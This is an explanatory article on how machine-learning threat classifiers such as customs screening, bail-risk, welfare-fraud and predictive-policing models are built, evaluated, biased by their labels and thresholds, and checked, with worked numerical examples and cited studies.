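# How machine-learning threat classifiers decide what counts as a threat, and how their decisions can be checked

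## What a threat classifier does and what it means to check one

A threat classifier is a machine-learning model that scores people, events or objects by the danger they appear to pose, so that someone can investigate, stop or attack the cases with the highest scores. Welfare agencies use such models to choose which claims to examine for fraud, and armed forces use them to list possible targets. Courts receive scores for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, security software ranks logins and files, and school cameras scan for guns. Security engineers use the term "threat model" differently, to mean a written list of what attackers might do to a system and how to prevent it. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide for software developers, describes this kind of list.

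The model is only one part of the decision. People choose the data it learns from, set the cut-off and act on the result, and a mistake at any of these points can send an investigator or an armed officer after someone harmless. An invented example shows the stages in order.

### One container, from record to result

Suppose a customs office wants to find smuggled goods among the containers that pass through its port, but cannot open them all. It has records of every container's manifest, importer registration, and ship's route. Its analysts use these records to compute the model's inputs, called features, such as the declared value per kilogram, the number of days since the importer registered, and whether the container changed ships on the way.

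Errors can enter when the inputs are recorded. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs, which staff type into a survey. Rudin (2018) calculates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error.

The customs office also needs past cases with known answers. It has 20,000 containers that officers opened in earlier years, and it gives each a label: 1 if the officers found contraband, 0 if they did not. They found it in 2,000. (Searches miss things, so "found" is already a stand-in for "present".)

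The classifier is then trained. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure, supervised learning, as a search through a family of functions for the one whose predictions deviate least from the labels. A loss function measures the deviation. Squared loss, for example, is the square of the difference between the label and the score. For an empty container, labelled 0, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.81 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01. The learning algorithm adjusts the function until the average loss over the training cases is low. The analysts keep some labelled cases out of training as a test set. If the function also predicts those well, they use it. If not, they change the settings and train again.

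A container of ceramic tiles now arrives, and the model gives it a score of 0.31. This is above the office's threshold of 0.25, so the container triggers an alert. The officer who reviews it sees that the importer registered last month, which probably raised the score. She finds no good reason to clear the container, so she orders an inspection. Her colleagues open it, find tiles, and record a 0, which joins the training data for next year's model. Another container, with a score of 0.12, leaves the port unopened and adds nothing to the data, whatever it held. The next model therefore learns mostly from containers that the current one flagged.

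Most of these stages exist without machine learning. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Automated Targeting System, which screens cargo and travellers at the border. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the system scores every inbound shipment by applying rules and weights to manifests and import filings, and in some places it holds shipments whose scores pass a threshold. CBP develops the rules from officers' experience, past cases, trends in suspicious activity and raw intelligence, whereas the invented office uses an algorithm to find the weights. Instead of scoring travellers, the system compares their details with watchlists and suspicious patterns, and officers review the matches.

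### The kinds of model

The customs office could use quite different models to turn features into a score.

The simplest threat classifier is a point scorecard. It adds a fixed number of points for each feature that is present, say two for an importer who registered within the last 90 days and three for a change of ship, and the total is the score. Staff can set the points by hand or fit them to past cases with a statistical method such as logistic regression.

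A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the importer new? did the container change ships?) until the case reaches an end point, called a leaf. The case's score is the share of training cases at that leaf that held contraband.

A single tree is easy to read, but small changes in the training data can change it a lot, so practitioners often combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the cases and features, and averages their scores. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can still read any one tree in an ensemble as a list of questions, but can't follow several hundred at once.

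A neural network passes the features through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ that acts roughly like a threshold, giving σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. Neural networks are the usual choice for images, sound and text, where useful features are hard to write by hand.

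All of these except the scorecard with hand-set points learn from labels. An anomaly detector can work without labels, which is useful when there are too few known attacks to learn from. It learns what ordinary cases look like and gives each new case an anomaly score for how far it departs from them. One common design trains a network to compress ordinary records and then rebuild them. If the network rebuilds a new record badly, the record is probably unlike the ones it trained on. An intruder who logs in at three in the morning from a new country would score high, but so would an employee who did the same on holiday. The detector only measures how unusual a case is, so somebody still has to decide whether the case is dangerous.

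### Counting the errors

To find out how well its model works, the customs office opens every container for a month, flagged or not. There are 10,000 of them. Sorting them by what the model did and what the officers found gives a table called a confusion matrix:

| | Contraband | No contraband | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 0.25 or more) | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
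| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all containers that held contraband, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The model flagged 80 of those 100, so its true positive rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is 80%. It also flagged 495 of the 9,900 containers without contraband, so its false positive rate is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged containers that held contraband, is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

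People often confuse the last two figures. A false positive rate of 5% means that the model flags 5% of harmless containers. Here, 86% of alerts are wrong because harmless containers outnumber the others by 99 to one. Accuracy is misleading too, since the model classified almost 95% of the containers correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would have classified 99% correctly.

All of these figures except the base rate would change if the office moved its threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the area under it as the probability that a randomly chosen real case has a higher score than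 a randomly chosen harmless one. The customs office can form 990,000 such pairs from its 100 containers with contraband and 9,900 without. If the contraband container scores higher in 891,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a group of 894 women. If someone divided every probability by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but doctors who relied on the probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more thorough operation.

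Such a model has lost calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about three in ten containers with scores near 0.3 hold contraband. Every container the customs model flagged had a score of at least 0.25, so at least a quarter of them should have held contraband, but only 14% did. The likely cause is the training data. Officers had picked those 20,000 containers because they looked suspicious, and one in ten held contraband, compared with one in a hundred in ordinary traffic. The office may be able to fix this by rescaling the scores, which would not change their order and so would not change the AUROC.

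### Why this score, is it right, and what should follow

In October 2025, an AI camera system mistook a bag of Doritos in a student's pocket for a gun. The student, 17-year-old Taki Allen, was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore after football practice. Police arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him (Salon, *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, 2026). Checking the system's decision could mean asking any of three questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other two.

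An explanation describes why the software gave this image a high score. A good one might point to the outline of the crisp bag or the way the light fell on it. That explanation could be accurate about the model even though the object is not a threat.

Validation checks whether the software's scores are right. It needs many cases, because a single false alarm could come from an excellent detector or a useless one. The evidence has to be something like the confusion matrix above, preferably from a place and period that the developers did not use. The ADNEX figure meets that standard because the developers built the model on data from 5,909 people who joined between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the later test joined between 2015 and 2019.

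A review of the action has to judge whether it was right to send armed officers on the strength of this alert. The answer depends on what else people knew or could quickly have found out, and on the harm that a mistake in either direction would do. Good statistics cannot settle this. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where they call it inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination (a high AUROC, for instance) and good calibration that a model is fit to guide surgery. A sound decision has to weigh the harm from each kind of error, and these measures do not include that harm.

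In practice, people tend not to ask the third question separately from the second. Researchers who study how police departments use AI write in the *Salon* article that "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties." They argue that once an alert exists, people turn from how likely it is to be true to what to do about it. The score may also leave out information needed for the decision. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this.

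### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. Either problem can prevent someone from finding out why the model gave a particular score. A secret model can be quite simple, though. If an agency refuses to publish its ten-line scorecard, for example, people could read it once a court ordered its release.

Even a system's existence can be secret. AI policing tools run in dozens of US cities, according to Salon, and no public registry tracks them all. People who know of a system may still have to sue for the details. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued under the Freedom of Information Act over a DHS programme called the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, according to its web page *Automated Targeting System*. EPIC says the programme gives travellers "risk assessment" scores, using data from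 the Automated Targeting System and other sources. The suit produced some documents, and in April 2017 EPIC was appealing for more. DHS's statement that the Automated Targeting System gives travellers no score does not contradict EPIC, since the scores come from a different programme, but a traveller at the border would have had little chance of working that out.

A court order cannot remove opacity that comes from complexity. The philosophers Stein and Raidl note that the designers of a neural network have full access to its training and can read every weight at every step, yet may still not understand how it learned. They attribute this to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences in the finished network, the process feeds back on itself, and it is sensitive to the particular data it runs on. Since these properties are part of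 how networks learn, removing them would mean a different way of learning, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity "may hence be irreducible". Their argument is conceptual, based on an analogy with complex systems in nature, and concerns how a network came to be. It does not rule out learning a good deal about what a finished network does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on both kinds of opacity in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain the assessment. Under the judgment, summarised in the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that pleads trade secrecy must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.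 The customer must also be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough to explain this. The Court suggested that the company might tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

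## How labels and stand-in measures define the threat

A company can explain exactly how someone's data changed their score without showing that the score measures the right thing. The score's meaning depends on the label the model learned to predict. If customs officers missed a false floor in a container, that container was labeled harmless in the training data, and the model learned to give low scores to similar containers.

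### What the labels record

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues use "construct" for what a developer wants to predict and "target" for the variable that stands in for it. For COMPAS, the construct is the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released. The target is a new arrest within two years or a failure to appear. This target leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes mistaken arrests. Police also watch some neighbourhoods more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the re-arrest label against Black people.

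Labels for fraud usually come from past investigations. In Rotterdam's welfare model, the "fraud" label included people who broke the rules unintentionally, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Amsterdam used the label "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, as Lighthouse Reports writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

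An anomaly detector has no labels and instead uses unusual behaviour as a proxy for hostile intent. It raises false alarms about harmless oddities and can also miss real threats. For example, a clerk who has stolen customer records every Friday for years looks normal because the copying is part of her usual pattern.

Ordinary testing does not reveal a bad label, because the test cases carry the same kind of label as the training cases. A model could predict re-arrest perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffends. To detect such errors, a researcher needs a second measure of the threat that does not depend on the label.

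### When cost stood in for illness

The best-measured example of a wrong label comes from medicine, where diagnoses and laboratory tests can provide a second measure of patients' health. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software ranks people by predicted risk, as a threat classifier does, but it is used to select patients for help.

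The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for the years 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

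Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar health costs, which the software used as its label. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

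Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on those who were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic, and distrust or bias between doctors and patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

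To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the label, and tested them on the third of patients held out of training. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

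| Label the model learned | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each model predicts the other two outcomes fairly well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

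The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The change did not require a new kind of model or new inputs.

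The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can only record illnesses in people they see, and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the real gap in health may have been larger. The hospital could still measure a patient's blood pressure regardless of what an insurer had spent, but an agency looking for fraud or terrorism has no comparable test for people it never investigated.

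### Answers that exist only where someone looked

The customs office learns what was in a container only if an officer opens it. This is the selective labels problem, which *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes as a gap that past human decisions leave in the record of outcomes. It affects many of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied. The lender Upstart has repayment records only for people who received loans, and the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people whom employers have already hired. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't observe what that person would have done on bail.

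Each case has features x and a true status y, where y = 1 means a real threat. The variable d is 1 if someone investigated the case and 0 if nobody did. The agency knows y only where d = 1. It can handle the missing values of y in two simple ways, but both can produce errors.

It can treat every uninvestigated case as harmless. The recorded label, s, is then 1 only if the case was a threat and someone investigated it, so the model learns

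p(s=1|x) = p(d=1|x) × p(y=1|x, d=1).

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone investigated a case like this one. The second is the share of such investigations that found a threat. A case can therefore score high because it resembles dangerous cases or because it resembles cases that investigators tended to pick.

Suppose two groups have the same true fraud rate of 5%. Investigators check a random 20% of group A and a random 5% of group B, and they detect every fraud among the people they check.

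| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual frauds | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 1% | 0.25% |

A model trained on these records will predict that people in group A are four times as likely to commit fraud, even though the whole difference comes from where the investigators looked.

The agency could instead discard the uninvestigated cases and train on the rest. This works in the example only because investigators chose people at random, and they found fraud in 5% of those they checked in each group. Suppose instead that they investigated people in group B only after a credible tip-off, and found 100 frauds in 500 investigations. The model would then learn a rate of 20% for group B and 5% for group A, and would now overestimate fraud in group B. In general, p(y=1|x, d=1) equals p(y=1|x)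 only if, among cases with the same features, the choice to investigate is unrelated to whether there was fraud. This condition will often fail, because experienced investigators act on information that never reaches the database, such as a nervous answer or a neighbour's call.

Even an observed outcome can also mislead if someone has already acted to reduce the risk. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted hospital readmission and learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Hospitals were more likely to put these patients in intensive care, and the better care kept them from coming back. In the same way, a security model could rate a heavily guarded embassy as low risk because its guards prevent attacks, and an agency that relied on the rating might remove them.

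### How flags become new labels

The problem of selective labels gets worse when the model's output determines which cases are investigated next. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, a system that the Los Angeles police and others have used, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate for its area, and the effect fades with time. Because PredPol uses only recorded incidents, it predicts where police or residents will record crime next.

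In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to find drug crime. They combined historical police records with an artificial population of likely drug users built from public health data. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) report in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the software kept sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true rate of drug use.

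Ensign and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. An urn contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mixture of balls represents what the software has learned about crime in the two places.

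Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle at an even mix of red and black balls. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. A neighbourhood with a longer police record therefore tends to keep more of the patrols, even though the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ, even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Let A have n_A balls and a crime rate of λ_A, and let B have n_B and λ_B. When a ball does go into the urn, the chance that it belongs to B is

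n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the odds that the next ball added belongs to B are always 1.1 times the odds of drawing a B ball from the current urn. The mixture keeps drifting towards B, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit every patrol goes there, whereas a fair allocation would give B about 52% of the patrols. The proof does not cover how fast this happens, and with rates this close the drift would be slow.

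They also ran the urn with the Oakland data. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest area and 7 in an area chosen at random, a difference of a factor of 87. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second, a difference of a factor of about 1.6. In proportion to estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 61% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, with old records gradually dropping out, the urn ended up sending every patrol there.

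Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where police patrolled. They did not remove it in the simulations, even though Ensign and colleagues made the favorable assumption that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to its true rate. Discarding a larger share of the incidents that police discovered in the more heavily patrolled area did work. If police go to one area on 90% of days and another on the remaining 10%, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. With this correction, the urn settled near the correct allocation, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it.

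These are simulations, and neither group measured what police using the software did. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, so patrols find crime but never reduce it. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might fail if residents report crime, or police discover it, at rates that do not match the true crime rates, and they say there is considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. Their work shows convincingly that the loop can arise without prejudiced officers, since officers in the model always record exactly what they find. Measuring how strong the loop is in a given city would require field data.

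The same loop can form whenever people use a score to decide where to search. The customs office, for example, would learn very little about a smuggling method that its model had never flagged.

### Learning from a few known threats

In computer security, analysts often have a short list of confirmed attacks and a huge number of unexamined events. They know that some of the unexamined events are attacks too. They can treat all of the unexamined events as unlabelled rather than harmless, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning.

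The standard result here is due to Elkan and Noto. Let s = 1 for a confirmed attack and s = 0 for everything else. An ordinary classifier can learn p(s=1|x), the chance that an event with features x is on the confirmed list. The analysts want p(y=1|x), the chance that it is an attack. Only real attacks are on the list, so

p(s=1|x) = p(y=1|x) × p(s=1|y=1, x).

The last term is the share of attacks with these features that someone has confirmed. If this share is the same for every kind of attack, it is a constant, c, and

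p(y=1|x) = p(s=1|x) / c.

For instance, if analysts have confirmed one attack in five, c is 0.2, and an event with a 10% chance of being on the list has a 50% chance of being an attack.

Analysts rarely know c, but they can sometimes estimate it by setting aside some confirmed attacks before training and averaging the classifier's output for them. If no harmless event shares those attacks' features, p(y=1|x) is 1 for each of them and the classifier's output should be close to c. If the features of attacks and harmless events overlap, the average is too low, and dividing by it overstates the probability that each event is an attack.

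Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change their order, so an analyst who only wants the 50 most suspicious events doesn't need the correction. It is necessary for working out how many attacks are going unnoticed.

The condition that confirmed cases are typical of all real ones is harder to meet. The fraud example fails it, because investigators caught 20% of the frauds in group A but only 5% of those in group B. They caught 125 of the 1,000 frauds, so the overall c is 0.125. Dividing the recorded rates by 0.125 gives 8% for group A and 2% for group B. This corrects the total number of frauds but leaves the false fourfold difference between the groups. Using a separate c for each group would give the correct 5% in both, but the agency would have to know how much fraud it had missed in each.

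Sometimes no correction is possible. Suppose a company has caught every known data thief by scanning outgoing email. Thieves who use memory sticks never appear on its list, so p(s=1|x) is zero for them, and dividing by any c leaves it at zero.

### Features that carry a deleted trait

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by removing a protected trait, such as ethnicity, from the inputs, but the trait can still affect the scores through features that correlate with it. In the fraud example, the agency might delete the group column but keep each person's district. If 90% of group A live in the north, 90% of group B live in the south, and the recorded fraud rates are still 1% and 0.25%, then the recorded rate is 0.925% in the north and 0.325% in the south. A model that uses only the district will give group A an average score of 0.865% and group B 0.385%. The gap shrinks from fourfold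 to a little over twofold, but adding other features that differ between the groups, such as language or type of work, can restore much of the original gap.

Lighthouse Reports found that language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity in Rotterdam's model, which used both the languages people spoke and how well they knew Dutch. Features that seem more acceptable can also introduce bias. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of parole software that ignores ethnicity but counts previous offences. That count may reflect biased policing and who agreed to plead guilty. They point out that developers who try to avoid bias by leaving out features must either keep some biased data or remove nearly all the data.

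A feature can be legitimate even if it correlates with a protected trait. Suppose most newly registered importers at the port come from one country. The customs office can compare new and established importers from that country. If the new ones smuggle more often, and the same holds for other countries, the registration date helps predict smuggling apart from nationality. If the difference disappears within each country, the date was only standing in for nationality.

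This comparison depends on accurate labels. Previous arrests may predict re-arrest within every ethnic group simply because the police keep returning to people they already know. Kusner and Loftus therefore recommend asking how the data were produced. In their example of a visa decision, a person's country influences their religion, and both influence the outcome. A model that used only the applicant's type of work would give the same answer if the applicant had a different religion. This property is called counterfactual fairness. To test for it, a developer has to state which traits influence which. Kusner and Loftus warn that data alone generally cannot settle this, because many causal accounts can fit the same records.

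Even a feature that passes these tests may be legally unacceptable. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination. That conclusion does not depend on whether language helps predict fraud.

### The case against scoring people, and the reply

Wang and colleagues think such problems are too general to fix one model at a time. They object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS.

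"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. Besides poor labels and unrepresentative training data, it argues that an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. For example, setting a higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score may itself make reoffending more likely. The paper also questions whether anyone can predict many social outcomes well, and cites Dressel and Farid's finding that a linear model with two features did almost as well as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, with 137. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups. People can also game the inputs. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need a beating to send them a message, and they can easily guess which answer will lower their score. Finally, giving people a proper way to contest their scores would take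 much of the labour the system was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, so its developer must show how it avoids these flaws. They call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead say that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

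The researchers found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but for Velogica, a life insurance system, all of it was partial or circumstantial. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but the stronger evidence is still missing. Their definition also leaves out many threat classifiers. They exclude PredPol because it makes decisions about places, and by the same reasoning their argument would not directly cover shipping container screening, malware detection or gun detection on cameras. Amsterdam's model, which was designed to replicate the first screening by welfare staff, is closer to what they call automating judgment. They think this has its own flaws, since a model trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias.

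Defenders of scoring can reply that people use proxies too. An officer who searches a nervous traveller is treating nervousness as a sign of guilt, and nobody can inspect how much weight she gives it. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's existing human process was also biased, but in a different direction from the city's first model. Staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

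The health study offers some support for this reply. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2% of those who entered the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records but corrected only a small part of the bias, while changing the label removed most of it. Outsiders could find the proxy and test another because the manufacturer had written it down.

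Removing a model doesn't necessarily remove the proxies, but that doesn't show that a particular model is better than the people it replaces. An agency has to establish that by comparing the two. As alternatives to both, Wang and colleagues suggest published rules, simple formulas that staff can work out by hand, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, although they doubt that a lottery would be suitable for setting bail. Caseworkers may also have different prejudices, so a claimant might be luckier with one than another, whereas everyone scored by the same model is exposed to the same bad label.

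## How a threshold turns a score into a flag

A model only ranks cases by score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before an investigator looks at the case. When the customs office opened every container for a month, its threshold of 0.25 produced 575 flags, 80 of them correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the same scores might have produced 150 flags, 50 of them correct. The other 425 containers would have left the port as ordinary cargo, including 30 that held contraband.

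### Where to cut the list

The office could keep a fixed cut-off, such as 0.25. It could instead flag a fixed share, such as the 10% of containers with the highest scores. Or it could flag as many containers as its inspectors can open, so if they can open 600 a month, it flags the 600 with the highest scores. The table shows how many of 10,000 containers each rule would flag in two invented months.

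| Rule | Quiet month: no score reaches 0.25 | Bad month: 2,000 scores reach 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.25 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quota of 600 | 600 | 600 |

With a fixed share or a quota, the office always flags someone, even in a month with no smugglers. Rotterdam used a fixed share when it picked the top 10% of welfare recipients. "High risk" on such a list only means a higher risk than other people's, so a claimant whose circumstances haven't changed can enter the top 10% when people with higher scores stop claiming.

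A fixed cut-off judges each case by its own score, but it can produce more flags than the staff can handle. It also relies on a score of 0.25 meaning the same thing from one year to the next. A quota at least matches the number of flags to the time available for reviewing them.

### When threats are rare

Suppose a security agency scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its model catches 90% of the threats and has a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore flags 90 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so the list of flagged people contains about 111 harmless people for every real threat.

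In general, if b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate,

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before scoring, the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, here 90, which raises them to about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but threats are so rare that a flagged person is still almost certainly harmless.

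The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the flags to be correct, assuming the model still caught 90 threats. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it usually causes the model to miss more threats.

If the agency gives all 10,089 flagged people a second test with the same error rates, 81 threats and about 100 harmless people remain flagged, and precision rises to 45%. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first test's. An analyst who reviews the same phone records that produced the score will tend to find the same harmless people suspicious.

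### What each mistake costs

A precision of 0.9% may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at a file, and it would be monstrous if a flag led to an arrest. Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless case, and C_FN the cost of missing a real threat. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

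p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In this rule, a correct decision has zero cost, so the cost of a mistake has to be the extra harm it does compared with the correct decision. Suppose it costs the customs office €500 to open a container, whatever is inside, and a load of contraband that gets through does €2,000 of harm. A needless inspection wastes €500. Missing a load costs €1,500 more than catching it, because catching it would still have required the €500 inspection. The threshold should then be 500/(500 + 1,500), or 0.25.

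The threshold depends only on how bad a miss (C_FN) is relative to a false flag (C_FP), so anyone can calculate the ratio implied by a threshold t using C_FN/C_FP = (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.25 implies that a miss is three times as bad as a false flag. A threshold of 0.5 implies that they are equally bad, even if a developer chose it only because it looks neutral.

The agency that runs the model usually decides how much each kind of error counts, whether or not it writes this down, but anyone wrongly flagged bears the harm of a false alarm. In Amsterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports, investigators could demand a welfare applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit their home. A finance department can look up how much the city loses on mistaken payments, but it has no comparable figure for the harm done by a frightening home visit.

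The harm from a mistake also depends on what the flag leads to, so one score can reasonably have several thresholds, like the two the hospital used in the health-cost study.

In war, wrongly flagging a civilian as a threat can get that person killed, and lawyers dispute how much doubt an attacker may accept. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denies that any such legal presumption exists and calls for commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have. Neither text specifies a probability, so whoever sets a threshold for a targeting model has to choose one.

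### Scores learned from a different mix of cases

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. A model's score often isn't one, because threats are usually more common in the training data than among the cases the model will score. Amsterdam trained its welfare model on past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports found that more than 50% of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy". The city's existing process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The new model sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

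If the share of real cases changes from π₀ in the training data to π₁ in use, Bayes' theorem gives a correction to the odds:

new odds = s/(1 − s) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

where s is the score. The correction removes the starting odds that the model absorbed in training and puts the real ones in their place. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. With a training share of 50%, the old starting odds are 1. With a real rate of 7%, the new ones are 0.075. The product is 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

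So an applicant just above the cut-off may have had a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. If the threshold of 0.56 were a real probability, it would imply that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case. A real probability of 9% implies instead that a missed case is about ten times worse than a needless investigation. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

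These figures assume that the score was calibrated on the training data, with a share of exactly 50%. If the share was 55%, the answer is 7%. They also assume that the true rate is 7%, but that is only the share of people the old process flagged, and nobody measured how many cases it missed. The answer would be about 4% if the true rate were 3%, and 18% if it were 15%.

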